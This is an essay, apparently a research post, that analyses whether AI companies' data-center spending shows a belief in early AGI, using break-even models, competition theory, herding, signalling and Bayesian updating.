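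The slower depreciation rate allows for buildings, which last much longer than chips. Alphabet says that 35% of its recent technical spending went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years, and the rest to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Microsoft put about three-quarters of its third-quarter spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). The factor in the last row is higher because most of the spending comes late in the period, so less of the equipment has worn out by the end.

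Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company, as though it expected to be the only one left in 2027.

| Company | Spending in 2022 ($ billion) | Spending 2024–2027 ($ billion) | Productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

These factors don't rank the companies by their belief in AGI. Oracle has the highest factor largely because it started with so little equipment, while Amazon's large 2022 budget included many warehouses. Oracle also takes less risk than its factor suggests, because AI developers have agreed in advance to buy much of its capacity. Under some of its contracts, customers pay for the chips upfront or supply their own.

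### Why the result doesn't reveal a belief in AGI

In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI became 2.7 times as productive before 2024, and the companies spent the next four years building the equipment to take advantage of it. The last dollar they invest breaks even, even though the chance of another jump in productivity during those years is close to zero.

In the break-even formula, V_N equals I for that last dollar. The company loses nothing on it if AGI comes late, so p\* is zero, and a product optimist would build just as much as the model says. The spending does rule out a skeptic who shares the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years, because a company with that view would expect to lose a great deal of money.

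The product optimist needs a large gain, but one far smaller than people usually expect from AGI. Before the jump, the AI sector produced about 3% of US output. If no further jumps follow, its share rises to 8%, and AI adds 5.4% to GDP by 2030, or about 0.8% a year.

Wachter and Wachter also consider more dramatic futures by adding a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and a separate 50% chance of one in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

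| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% |

Wachter and Wachter assumed these probabilities rather than inferring them from the companies' spending. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite public forecasts of AGI to show how uncertain the near future is. Citing the 25% chance of a "singularity" as the hyperscalers' own belief would mistake the paper's assumption for the companies' view.

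For the years after 2030, the paper uses a 4% yearly chance of another jump in AI productivity, inferred from share prices. Stock prices in May 2026 implied that real dividends would grow by about 7% a year. If each jump raises AI productivity by 169%, a yearly chance of about 4% gives that growth on average. At best, this measures what shareholders expect, and it is based on the S&P 500 as a whole, not just the five companies.

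**Different beliefs, same spending.** Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies may have built some of their data centers in anticipation of later jumps. If so, the jump that has already happened must be smaller than 2.7. Their model can show how much smaller. Suppose AI is already A times as productive as before the boom, and a company thinks there is a probability p that it will become J times more productive next year. The stock of equipment it wants, as a multiple of its original stock, is

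A × [(1 − p) + p·J^(2/3)]^(3/2).

The table gives three sets of beliefs that all lead to the same answer.

| Productivity jump so far (A) | Further jump the company expects (J) | Chance of it next year (p) | Desired stock of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | None | 0% | 2.7 times the original |
| 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 50% | 2.7 times the original |
| None | 60-fold | 6.5% | 2.7 times the original |

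The 60-fold jump represents Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter estimate that this would add $52 trillion a year to output, 60 times what the AI sector produced before the boom.

We can't tell from the total alone which row describes the hyperscalers. A company in the first row is satisfied with the AI it already has. A company in the last row sees no value yet in AI's progress since 2022 and is spending entirely on the chance of something like AGI. Even that company need not expect it soon, since a 6.5% chance each year comes to only about 24% over four years.

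The calculation shows what managers would have to believe for their spending to make sense, and Wachter and Wachter stress that the managers could be mistaken. Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need. If AI proves much less useful than managers expect, customers won't pay for more of it, and some of the companies that borrowed to build data centers may go bankrupt.

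The companies may also overinvest even if they are right about the technology, because each may be racing to win a market that can't support them all. In that case no single set of consistent beliefs would justify their total spending. Wachter and Wachter mention that companies may instead build less than their beliefs would justify, either because managers are cautious or because the companies want to keep prices high. The factor of 2.7 depends on the assumption that the companies, taken together, are not destroying value.

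### From large profits to early AGI

A LessWrong post uses the same budget data to conclude that hyperscalers expect AGI soon. It examines how much money the equipment has to earn and who could pay that much.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the equipment once the buildout is complete | 2024–2027 purchases, minus depreciation | $1.67 trillion |
| Yearly depreciation | 25% of $1.67 trillion | $417 billion |
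| Yearly return for investors | 15% of $1.67 trillion | $250 billion |
| Gross profit required each year | 417 + 250 | $667 billion |
| Savings that customers need to make | 3 × 667, if the AI industry keeps one-third | $2.0 trillion |
| US wages for work that AI could help with | 59% of all US wages | $8.46 trillion |
| Required saving on that work | 2.0 / 8.46 | 24% |

Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs, before depreciation. The post argues that finance departments at the hyperscalers must have done similar sums. Because they still approved the spending, it concludes that they expect AI to transform work within about four years and so believe in early AGI.

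The required profit of $667 billion a year is a reasonable figure, although one adjustment would lower it and another would raise it. The lower figure comes from excluding replacements for equipment the companies already owned in 2022, which their older businesses were already paying for. Subtracting that original $620 billion of equipment leaves about $1.05 trillion, which needs to earn only $419 billion a year.

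However, $1.67 trillion is also the stock in Wachter and Wachter's simplified model, where the companies do most of their building in the first year. On the actual schedule, they would own about $2.16 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027, and the equipment above the 2022 level would have to earn about $617 billion a year.

Comparing that profit only with US wages makes the target look harder to reach than it is, because the hyperscalers sell worldwide. If a third of the savings came from customers abroad, the required saving on US work would fall from 24% to 16%. AI can also earn money without reducing anyone's wage bill, for instance by making advertising more effective.

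A 24% saving in labor would mean that AI did nearly ten hours of a 40-hour week for the average worker in the exposed part of the economy. That would be a remarkable change in four years, but the saving comes to about 14% of all US wages, whereas AGI is AI that can do most economically valuable work.

The $2.0 trillion is also only about 6% of US GDP, close to the 5.4% in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, which has no further breakthroughs. According to the post, the gain would be about 50 times what Acemoglu expects, but that figure compares a share of wages with his estimate for the whole economy. As a share of GDP, the gain is about nine times his 0.7%.

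The post counts work as exposed only if it is within the *current* cognitive abilities of AI. If that estimate is right, the $8.46 trillion doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable. Employers would have to adopt existing systems quickly and use them well, and a company could expect that without expecting AGI.

The post is right that the data centers have to bring in revenue soon. Equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year is worth 32% of its price after four years, so a hyperscaler can't wait until 2040 for customers. But this sets a deadline for AGI only if nothing less than AGI could bring in the revenue.

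**Competition.** The post says there is no comfortable middle outcome, because open-weight models are only about eight months behind the best models and cost a twentieth as much. It describes three possible futures. In one, AGI arrives and the leading companies stay ahead, so the hyperscalers get paid. In another, governments ban open-weight models, and the hyperscalers get paid whether or not AI transforms the economy. In the third, open-weight models catch up, and competition removes the profits no matter how capable AI becomes.

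In the post's account, AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for profit, because the hyperscalers could earn their money back without it in the second future and lose money despite having it in the third. A company that accepted this reasoning would have to consider competition at least as carefully as when AGI will arrive.

### When large revenue would need something close to AGI

A defender of the post could reply that the two beliefs are similar in practice. To save 24% on such a wide range of work, employers would have to let AI complete whole tasks with little supervision, and then either cut staff or produce much more with the same staff. Systems that could do this across most office jobs within four years might not be far from AGI. A manager who claims to expect the revenue but not the technology may not have noticed that the revenue depends on it.

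This reply becomes more convincing as the AI industry's share of the savings falls. The following results assume that the required profit stays fixed at $667 billion.

| Share of savings the industry keeps | Required saving on exposed US work | As a share of all US wages |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 24% | 14% |
| One-fifth | 39% | 23% |
| One-tenth | 79% | 47% |
| 2.2% | 358% | 211% |

The last row uses Nordhaus's estimate of the share innovators have kept in the past. It is impossible, because customers would have to save more on wages than they spend on them. If hyperscalers kept one-tenth of the savings, AI would have to replace nearly half the value of all paid work in the country for them to earn their money back, which is close to the definition of AGI. So a hyperscaler that expects strong competition and still expects to earn its money back from wage savings probably believes in something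 like AGI. One that expects to keep a third of the savings has much less need to believe this.

We can put numbers on this disagreement. Suppose a hyperscaler will build only if it sees at least a 60% chance of earning enough revenue. It is sure of the revenue if AGI comes early, and it thinks there is a chance s of earning it even if AGI comes late. It then needs a probability of early AGI of at least

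(0.6 − s) / (1 − s).

| Chance of enough revenue if AGI comes late (s) | Lowest probability of early AGI at which the company builds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% or more | 0% |

The post in effect assumes that s is very low. If the hyperscalers agree, their spending is strong evidence that they expect AGI soon. If they think s is about 50%, they would build even if they gave early AGI only a one-in-five chance. At 60%, the decision no longer depends on whether they expect early AGI.

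The best evidence about s is what customers are already paying. Microsoft Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion in the quarter that ended in August.

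Together these three businesses have revenue of about $285 billion a year. If that revenue grew by 50% a year, it would reach about $960 billion in three years. At a gross margin of 60%, gross profit would be about $577 billion, which is most of the $667 billion, before counting Amazon or Meta. A product optimist could find this plausible by assuming that current growth continues for three more years.

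Such growth is hard to sustain, though, and some of it comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. If those investors are paying for a chance at AGI, part of today's cloud revenue already depends on their belief in it. The figures therefore support a moderate value of s better than a high one.

Executives also cite ordinary demand to explain their spending. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October 2026 that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that as AI agents do more valuable work, businesses will pay by usage, with "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

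Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the latest earnings calls and found none at Amazon or Alphabet. This is weak evidence that the companies' leaders think AGI is far off, because a chief executive who expected it in 2028 might still prefer to talk to shareholders about signed orders. But it shows that two of the biggest spenders can defend their budgets to investors without mentioning superintelligence.

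Nadella and Jassy could be describing very capable systems. Agents that do a quarter of exposed office work by 2030 would be much of the way to AGI, and someone who expects them should probably not dismiss early AGI as absurd. The spending may therefore be reasonable evidence that the hyperscalers reject very low probabilities of early AGI, such as the skeptic's 1%, even if it can't show that they consider early AGI likely.

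### Whether the borrowed money is different

Cahn made a narrower argument in 2025 that avoids some of these problems. He accepted that Microsoft and Amazon might be building for the adoption of existing AI. But he saw a "second push", funded by debt, at companies such as Oracle, Meta and the cloud provider CoreWeave, and argued that only the pursuit of AGI could explain spending on that scale. He suggested comparing the probability of AGI implied by total data-center spending with the probability implied by scientists' reasoning, and thought the gap between them was growing.

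Dividing the companies this way is better than adding them all together because it allows for product optimists. It also leads to a rough prediction that companies building for adoption would have less reason to spend as much as they could afford.

That division has not held up well. Amazon now has the largest budget and expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous 12 months, those three and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down 70% from a year earlier.

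Alphabet, which Cahn did not include in the second push, has also turned to outside money. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that its capital expenditure in the quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Alphabet's cloud revenue had also doubled in a year, and that much demand gives it good reason to borrow for more data centers whatever its AGI timelines. It might have become more confident of AGI since 2025, but the borrowing does not show that.

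Oracle fits Cahn's description more closely. By September 2026 it had $125 billion of debt, and it had smaller cash reserves and a lower credit rating than its large cloud rivals, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). It also had $664 billion in signed but unfulfilled orders. Its borrowing is therefore a bet that its customers will pay, and any belief in AGI behind the spending may be the customers' rather than Oracle's.

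Cahn claimed that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments that companies were *proposing* for the coming decade, including data centers that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. Whether he is right depends on what a gigawatt of capacity costs. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion but cite another estimate as high as $40 billion. The table compares the cost of these proposals with the equipment that Wachter and Wachter's scenarios could support.

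| | At $12.5 billion per gigawatt | At $40 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 gigawatts | $1.25 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Cost of 250 gigawatts | $3.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Capacity supported in the moderate scenario ($1.8 trillion of equipment) | 141 gigawatts | 44 gigawatts |
| Capacity supported in the transformative scenario ($4.7 trillion) | 380 gigawatts | 119 gigawatts |
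| Capacity supported in the singularity scenario ($12.8 trillion) | 1,020 gigawatts | 319 gigawatts |

At the lower cost, 100 gigawatts would be worth building even if AI made no further jumps. At the higher cost, it would take at least one more 2.7-fold jump to justify 100 gigawatts, and two to justify 250. If the higher cost is right, Cahn's argument is strongest for the most ambitious proposals. But companies have not yet paid for most of that capacity and can still change their minds.

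Among companies that have already spent the money, Meta best supports Cahn's argument. It has no cloud business on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's to fill its data centers if its own AI products disappoint. Gerut reports that Meta's capital expenditure nearly doubled in a year. In October, Meta told investors that its Muse AI was still very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow it to become profitable with enough revenue. A product optimist could accept that plan, but would need more faith in unproven products than Amazon needs to build for customers who are already waiting.

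## Ruling out other reasons to spend

A company may build a data center to keep up with a rival, reassure its investors or attract researchers, whatever it thinks about AGI. In the break-even formula, such benefits make up B, the value the company receives from investing whether AGI comes early or late. B includes any loss that the company avoids by investing. In the base example, a $100 million investment is worth $300 million if AGI comes early and $20 million if it comes late, so

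p\* = (80 − B) / 280.

| Side benefits B ($ million) | p\* | Who invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | AGI believer |
| 40 | 14% | AGI believer |
| 66 | 5% | AGI believer, with the product optimist just breaking even |
| 70 | 3.6% | AGI believer and product optimist |
| 80 | 0% | All three companies |

With side benefits of $70 million, the product optimist expects to gain $4 million from building instead of losing $66 million. Those benefits could include $30 million from keeping up with a rival, $20 million from cheap capital and $20 million from easier recruiting. None of these would be enough alone to make the product optimist build, but together they are.

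### Racing a rival

Around 1980 several economists, including Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, modeled races to make a patentable discovery in which a company's past research has no effect on its current chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that nobody can pull ahead in these models, so companies compete vigorously until one makes the discovery. The paper studies races in which a company can gain a lead. A follower then gives up unless it can jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. An AI company that keeps spending while behind therefore probably thinks it can still overtake the leader, but it may be racing to sell coding assistants rather than to build AGI.

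A race can use up the entire value of the prize. *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1990) analyzes an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 million to each. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $100 million equally likely. A bid of $30 million wins 30% of the time, so it brings in $30 million on average, which is what it costs. Each company spends $50 million on average, for a total of $100 million, and neither expects a profit. The average total is still $100 million if more companies join.

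Competition also affects how fast companies build. A Sequoia Capital essay imagines an AI company that has no competitors and is certain AI will change as much as the internet did. It would take its time, wait for revenue and adjust its designs as the technology changed. The essay attributes much of the actual pace to Microsoft, Amazon and Google each responding to the others' expansion, and to the risk that rivals will take scarce land, power and labor first.

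### Whether a race needs a believer

A race for AGI generally makes sense only if someone believes in AGI, but the believer may not be the company whose spending we are trying to interpret.

Suppose an AGI believer builds a data center that it will use for ordinary AI products if AGI comes late. These products would take $140 million of profit from a product optimist's software business unless the product optimist builds too. B is then $140 million, above the $80 million at which p\* reaches zero, so the product optimist has to build even if it thinks the believer is completely wrong about AGI.

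The product optimist may also build if it only suspects that a believer exists. If r is the chance that a rival will build, B is 140r, and the product optimist invests when r is at least 47%. This threshold falls as the profit at risk rises, and with $1 billion at risk it would be 6.6%.

This can start a chain. Suppose a company with $1 billion at risk thinks there is a 10% chance that some unknown rival believes in early AGI, so it builds. A second company, with $140 million at risk, sees the construction and builds too. Neither gives early AGI more than a 5% chance, and the believer they feared may not exist. If the second company had expected everyone else to hold back, it would have held back too.

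A believer can also discourage its rivals. In the all-pay auction, suppose the prize is worth $100 million to a believer and $20 million to a doubter, and both know this. According to Baye and colleagues' formulas, the doubter bids 20% of the time, and average spending is $2 million for the doubter and $10 million for the believer. Two doubters who each valued the prize at $20 million would spend an average of $20 million between them, more than the $12 million total for the believer and the doubter. A doubter with no rival could win the prize for almost nothing.

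This discouragement depends on the bidders knowing exactly what the prize is worth to each other. Kirkegaard (2010) finds that if they are at all uncertain about this, total spending rises when one of two equal bidders comes to value the prize slightly more. AI companies don't know how much their rivals think AGI is worth, so Kirkegaard's assumption is more realistic here, although the result covers only two bidders and a small difference between them.

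The reply is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company. A race for AGI suggests that somebody takes AGI seriously, or that companies think somebody does. To test whether a particular company is a believer, an observer could watch what it does with new orders after its main rival withdraws. Without side benefits, the believer in the base example would still build, but the product optimist would not. A cancellation would suggest that the company had been building for defense. A slower schedule would be ambiguous, because even Sequoia Capital's confident company would build more slowly without rivals.

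### Keeping rivals out

An established company can also build capacity to stop a race from starting. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argues that capacity deters new competitors partly because it is irreversible. If the established company can already serve the whole market, a newcomer can't expect to make a profit.

*A theory of entry dissuasion* (Buccella and Fanti, 2020) sets out a simple version of the model. The price is 1 minus the total capacity of the two companies, and both sell everything they can produce. Suppose profits are in billions of dollars and a newcomer must pay a fixed cost of $40 million to enter.

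| Established company's capacity | Newcomer's best profit after its fixed cost | Does it enter? | Established company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $22.5 million | Yes | $125 million |
| 0.6 | $0 | No | $240 million |

If entry were impossible, the established company would choose a capacity of 0.5 and earn $250 million. Because entry is possible, it builds 20% more, whatever it believes about AGI, and keeps almost all of that profit. Capacity is free in the model, but even if the extra capacity cost $60 million, the company would be $55 million better off than if it let the newcomer in.

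A data center can deter rivals even when it is busy. In Spence's model, the established company may leave part of its capacity unused. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, looks more closely at how an established company's decisions affect what a newcomer expects after entering. According to Buccella and Fanti's summary, Dixit found that if the two would compete in the usual way after entry, the established company doesn't build capacity that it would leave idle.

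Timing and publicity are better clues to whether a company is building to deter competitors. Capacity deters only competitors that learn of it before they commit their own money, so a company trying to deter them would announce its plans early and have less reason to expand once they had built. Deterrence can't easily explain why Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft keep expanding against one another, because all three are already in the market. It might explain part of their effect on smaller companies, which Sequoia Capital describes as desperate to secure land and power before the giants buy it all. In the chemical industry, established companies rarely built excess capacity to keep competitors out, so an observer shouldn't assume deterrence is the motive without specific evidence.

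### Copying rivals to protect a career

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. A manager may be less likely to lose their job over a mistake if everyone else made it too.

Suppose a chief executive cares only about reputation. A mistake that rivals share costs the executive one month's pay, and a mistake made alone costs 20 months' pay. Building is a mistake if AGI comes late, and holding back is a mistake if it comes early. If rivals are building, the executive builds when

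20p ≥ 1 − p,

which means that p must be at least 4.8%. If rivals are holding back, the costs are reversed, and p must be at least 95%. An executive who gives early AGI a 5% chance therefore builds in the first case, while one who gives it 50% refuses in the second. Their decisions tell an observer what their rivals did and very little about what they believe.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of copying required good managers to have correlated information, so that they would tend to make the same choices. In a comment on their paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the correlation is not necessary except in degenerate cases. Copying may therefore arise in more situations than the original paper suggested.

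Companies can act alike without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe an investor as herding if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she learns they decided against it. For AI, the question is whether a company would have built without knowing its rivals' plans. In the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, many companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost thirteenfold a year. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Capex Arms Race* that traffic was actually doubling about once a year, and that only 5% of the installed fiber was in use by 2001. A company that built because it believed the false claim wasn't herding in Bikhchandani and Sharma's sense, even if its competitors did the same.

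An observer can test for copying by looking for a company that planned to spend less until its rivals announced their budgets, or by comparing early investors with late ones. An early investor had fewer companies to copy, so its decision is better evidence of its own views. Managers might also spend because they fear being fired. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so this fear is a poor explanation for Meta's spending. It could matter more for a chief executive whom the board can easily replace.

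### Spending cash that has no better use

RAND's caution about market structure is that a few rich companies may see few other attractive uses for their money. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) presents a similar theory about managers. It defines free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers would often rather invest it, because a larger company gives them more power, higher pay and more positions to promote their staff into.

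Suppose managers value a dollar paid to shareholders at 30 cents. Giving up a $100 million payout then costs them the equivalent of $30 million, which has the same effect on their decision as a B of $70 million. They would build the data center if they gave early AGI a 5% chance, even though shareholders with the same belief would want the cash.

Jensen's main evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left oil companies with a lot of cash but too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending heavily on exploration and development, although estimates of the value this created ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. They also bought retailers, mining companies and makers of office equipment, mostly with poor results. Jensen's explanation is that managers had the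 money and didn't want to return it to shareholders. An observer who overlooked this might have taken the exploration budgets as a sign that managers privately expected much higher oil prices.

Investors seem to have noticed the oil companies' waste. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration spending, while industrial companies' tended to rise when they announced more investment. A similar fall after a company announced more AI spending would suggest that investors suspected waste, but it wouldn't show what the managers believed.

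A better test is whether managers keep spending when they have to raise money from outside investors, who can examine the plan and refuse. Alphabet's latest capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow, so at least 17% of it had to come from savings, lenders or new shareholders. Spare cash therefore explains the latest spending less convincingly than it explains spending in 2025, when Meta, for example, still had cash left over after its investments. But this test depends on investors being skeptical, and they may not be during a boom.

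### Selling expensive shares

If investors are very optimistic about AI, a company can raise money cheaply by selling them new shares. Suppose its managers think the shares are worth two-thirds of the market price. Selling $100 million of them costs the existing owners a stake worth only about $67 million, so B is $33 million and p\* falls from 29% to about 17%. This counts as a side benefit only if investors would have paid less without the data center. Otherwise the company could get the same benefit by selling the shares and buying government bonds.

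Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models how such optimism affects the whole economy. Let q be the market value of existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it. The stock of capital then grows each year at a rate of

ψ ln q − δ,

where δ is depreciation and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. For illustration, suppose ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10%. The stock stays constant when q is 1.22, grows by about 10% a year when q is 1.5, and grows by about 25% a year when q is 2. Companies build faster because the market price is higher, even if the technology hasn't improved.

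In the main case, investors overestimate the return on AI capital and lower their estimate as the results come in. If they start by expecting an extra return of x₀, the amount left after t years is

x₀ / (1 + h₀t),

where h₀ is how quickly they learn at the start. With h₀ at 0.5, an expected extra return of six percentage points falls to three points after two years and 1.5 points after six.

In the model, AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of data centers sustainable. If companies build enough before investors learn that they were too optimistic, the economy keeps the extra capital after share prices fall. Otherwise, it returns to where it started. Data centers that stay in use for decades would therefore not prove that the people who financed them had been right. The optimism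 in the model is also about returns on AI capital, which investors could expect to be high even without AGI.

An observer can check for this motive by comparing a company's spending plans with its share price. A company that is taking advantage of cheap capital would sell shares when the price is high and cut its plans after a fall. A company that believes in early AGI and has plenty of its own cash would keep building unless the fall changed its view of AGI. This test works badly for an AI developer that depends on new investors, because it might have to cut back even if it strongly believed AGI was near.

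### Impressing investors, recruits and governments

A high share price can also influence managers who have no plans to sell shares. Brandenburger et al. show that managers who care about the current price may make the choice investors favor, even when their own better information supports a different one. This can happen even if many well-informed companies face a similar decision. If investors think every serious technology company needs an AI data center, a manager who privately disagrees may build one anyway.

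Computing can also help a company recruit researchers. Zuckerberg has said that having the most computing per researcher is a strategic advantage for both the research and "attracting top talent", according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. Researchers would value access to that computing even if AGI were thirty years away.

Governments are another audience for spending announcements. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to President Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025) reports that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, later described the figure as the company's total planned US investment,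 including business operations as well as data centers. The $600 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Meta expects from AGI.

A company that mainly wants to impress can stop once its audience approves. An observer should check whether it goes on to order chips and sign power contracts, and whether it also makes expensive investments that it doesn't publicize. If investors start to punish AI spending and the company continues anyway, it is probably not spending to impress them.

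**How imitation weakens a signal.** A signal can lose its meaning if people start to reward it. In the base example, the two AGI believers build data centers, while the six product optimists and two skeptics do not. Suppose investors notice and start paying more for the shares of any company that builds. A product optimist expects to lose $66 million on the data center itself, so it will build if looking like a believer is worth more than that.

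As product optimists start building too, investors can no longer be sure that a builder is a believer, so the reward for building shrinks. If the reward is proportional to the chance that a builder is a believer, and investors estimate this chance correctly, imitation stops at the point shown in the table.

| Reward if investors are certain a company is a believer ($ million) | Product optimists that build | Chance that a builder is a believer |
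|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0 | 100% |
| 99 | 1 | 67% |
| 132 | 2 | 50% |
| 198 | 4 | 33% |
| 264 | 6 | 25% |

With a full reward of $132 million, for example, two product optimists build. Half of the four builders are then believers, so each builder receives $66 million, and a third product optimist would gain nothing by joining. At $264 million, all six product optimists build, and the investment is no better evidence than in the earlier example where ordinary profits attracted them.

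The signal fails sooner if investors keep treating every builder as a certain believer, because a reward of $70 million is then enough to attract all six product optimists. An observer who learned in the early years that only believers built data centers would be wrong about most of the later builders.

Believers may respond by spending more. With a fixed reward of $70 million, a product optimist gains $4 million from the $100 million data center but would lose $6 million if the same facility cost $110 million. A believer would still gain $120 million. Only the believer would therefore profit from the more expensive project, until the reward rises. An industry's budgets can grow through this cycle of imitation and escalation even if nobody becomes more confident about AGI.

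### What executives say about spending too little

Several technology executives have defended their budgets by arguing that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made this argument early, in a 2024 earnings call that Dubach quotes: "The risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting."

Taken literally, such statements imply a low break-even probability, though people sometimes hear them as confidence about AGI. The more missing AGI would cost relative to building too early, the less likely early AGI has to be for building to make sense. If missing AGI would cost a company 20 times as much as building too early, it should build even if it gives early AGI only a 4.8% chance.

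Zuckerberg's reason for risking a couple of hundred billion dollars comes closest to a statement of short timelines. In the September 2025 interview that Smith reports, he said that a company might plan for superintelligence to arrive in five years and be "out of position" if it were possible in three. This fits a racing motive, because the danger he describes is being behind when the technology arrives. But even the slower company in his example expects superintelligence within five years. Someone who thought it was decades away would be unlikely to choose that comparison, although he was speaking in public and had a budget to defend.

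Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, has given a reason for spending that doesn't depend on any view about AGI. Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, quotes her telling a conference in October 2026 that companies must invest for long-term growth: "By the time you need it, it's too late." That fits the need to secure land and power before rivals do, but the same reasoning would apply to building a power station or a port.

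Dario Amodei, despite his own short timelines, has stressed the risk of spending too much. In an interview that Dubach quotes, he said that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue, it would go bankrupt even if it earned $800 billion. A company that expects AGI very soon can therefore still spend less than a richer company that doubts it, if buying computing a year or two too early would bankrupt it.

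## Deciding how far the evidence should move an estimate

Amodei's caution might mean that he doubts his own forecasts, or only that he fears bankruptcy. To judge between explanations like these, an observer has to compare how likely the behavior would be under each. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a change in probability.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company believes AGI will arrive soon. The observer also estimates that 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers would make a certain investment. Out of 1,000 such companies, 270 of the 300 believers and 420 of the 700 non-believers would invest. Believers make up 270 of the 690 companies that invest, so seeing the investment raises the estimate from 30% to only about 39%.

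The *likelihood ratio* is 90/60, or 1.5. Working with odds gives the same answer. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.64. Converting back to a probability gives 0.64/1.64, or 39%.

Now take an investment that only 30% of believers and 3% of non-believers would make. The likelihood ratio is 10.

| Investment | Believers who make it | Non-believers who make it | Estimate if the company invests | Estimate if it doesn't |
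|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Rare | 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |

Making the common investment is weak evidence of belief, but failing to make it is strong evidence of doubt. Making the rare investment is strong evidence of belief, but failing to make it is only weak evidence of doubt, because most believers don't make it either.

The break-even probability, p\*, can be used to calculate these percentages. An observer is usually unsure of p\* because the value of a data center after AGI is hard to estimate. The observer might see a 60% chance that p\* is 5% or less, in which case both the AGI believer and the product optimist would build. They might also see a 30% chance that it is between 5% and 50%, so that only the believer would build, and a 10% chance that it is higher and neither would. The believer would then have a 90% chance of building, and the product optimist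 a 60% chance. For the rare investment, the chances for the same three ranges of p\* would be 3%, 27% and 70%.

The result for the rare investment depends heavily on the share of non-believers who would make it, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If that share is 10% rather than 3%, seeing the investment raises the estimate to 56% instead of 81%. If it is only 1%, the estimate rises to 93%.

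How the observer found the investment also matters. Suppose a company had ten separate chances to make a rare investment and took one. Someone who hears only about that one would put the chance that the company believes in early AGI at 81%. But a believer would take three of the ten on average, and would take exactly one with a probability of 12%, compared with 23% for a non-believer. An observer who counts all ten decisions would therefore lower the estimate from the original 30% to about 19%.

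### Why a believer might hold back

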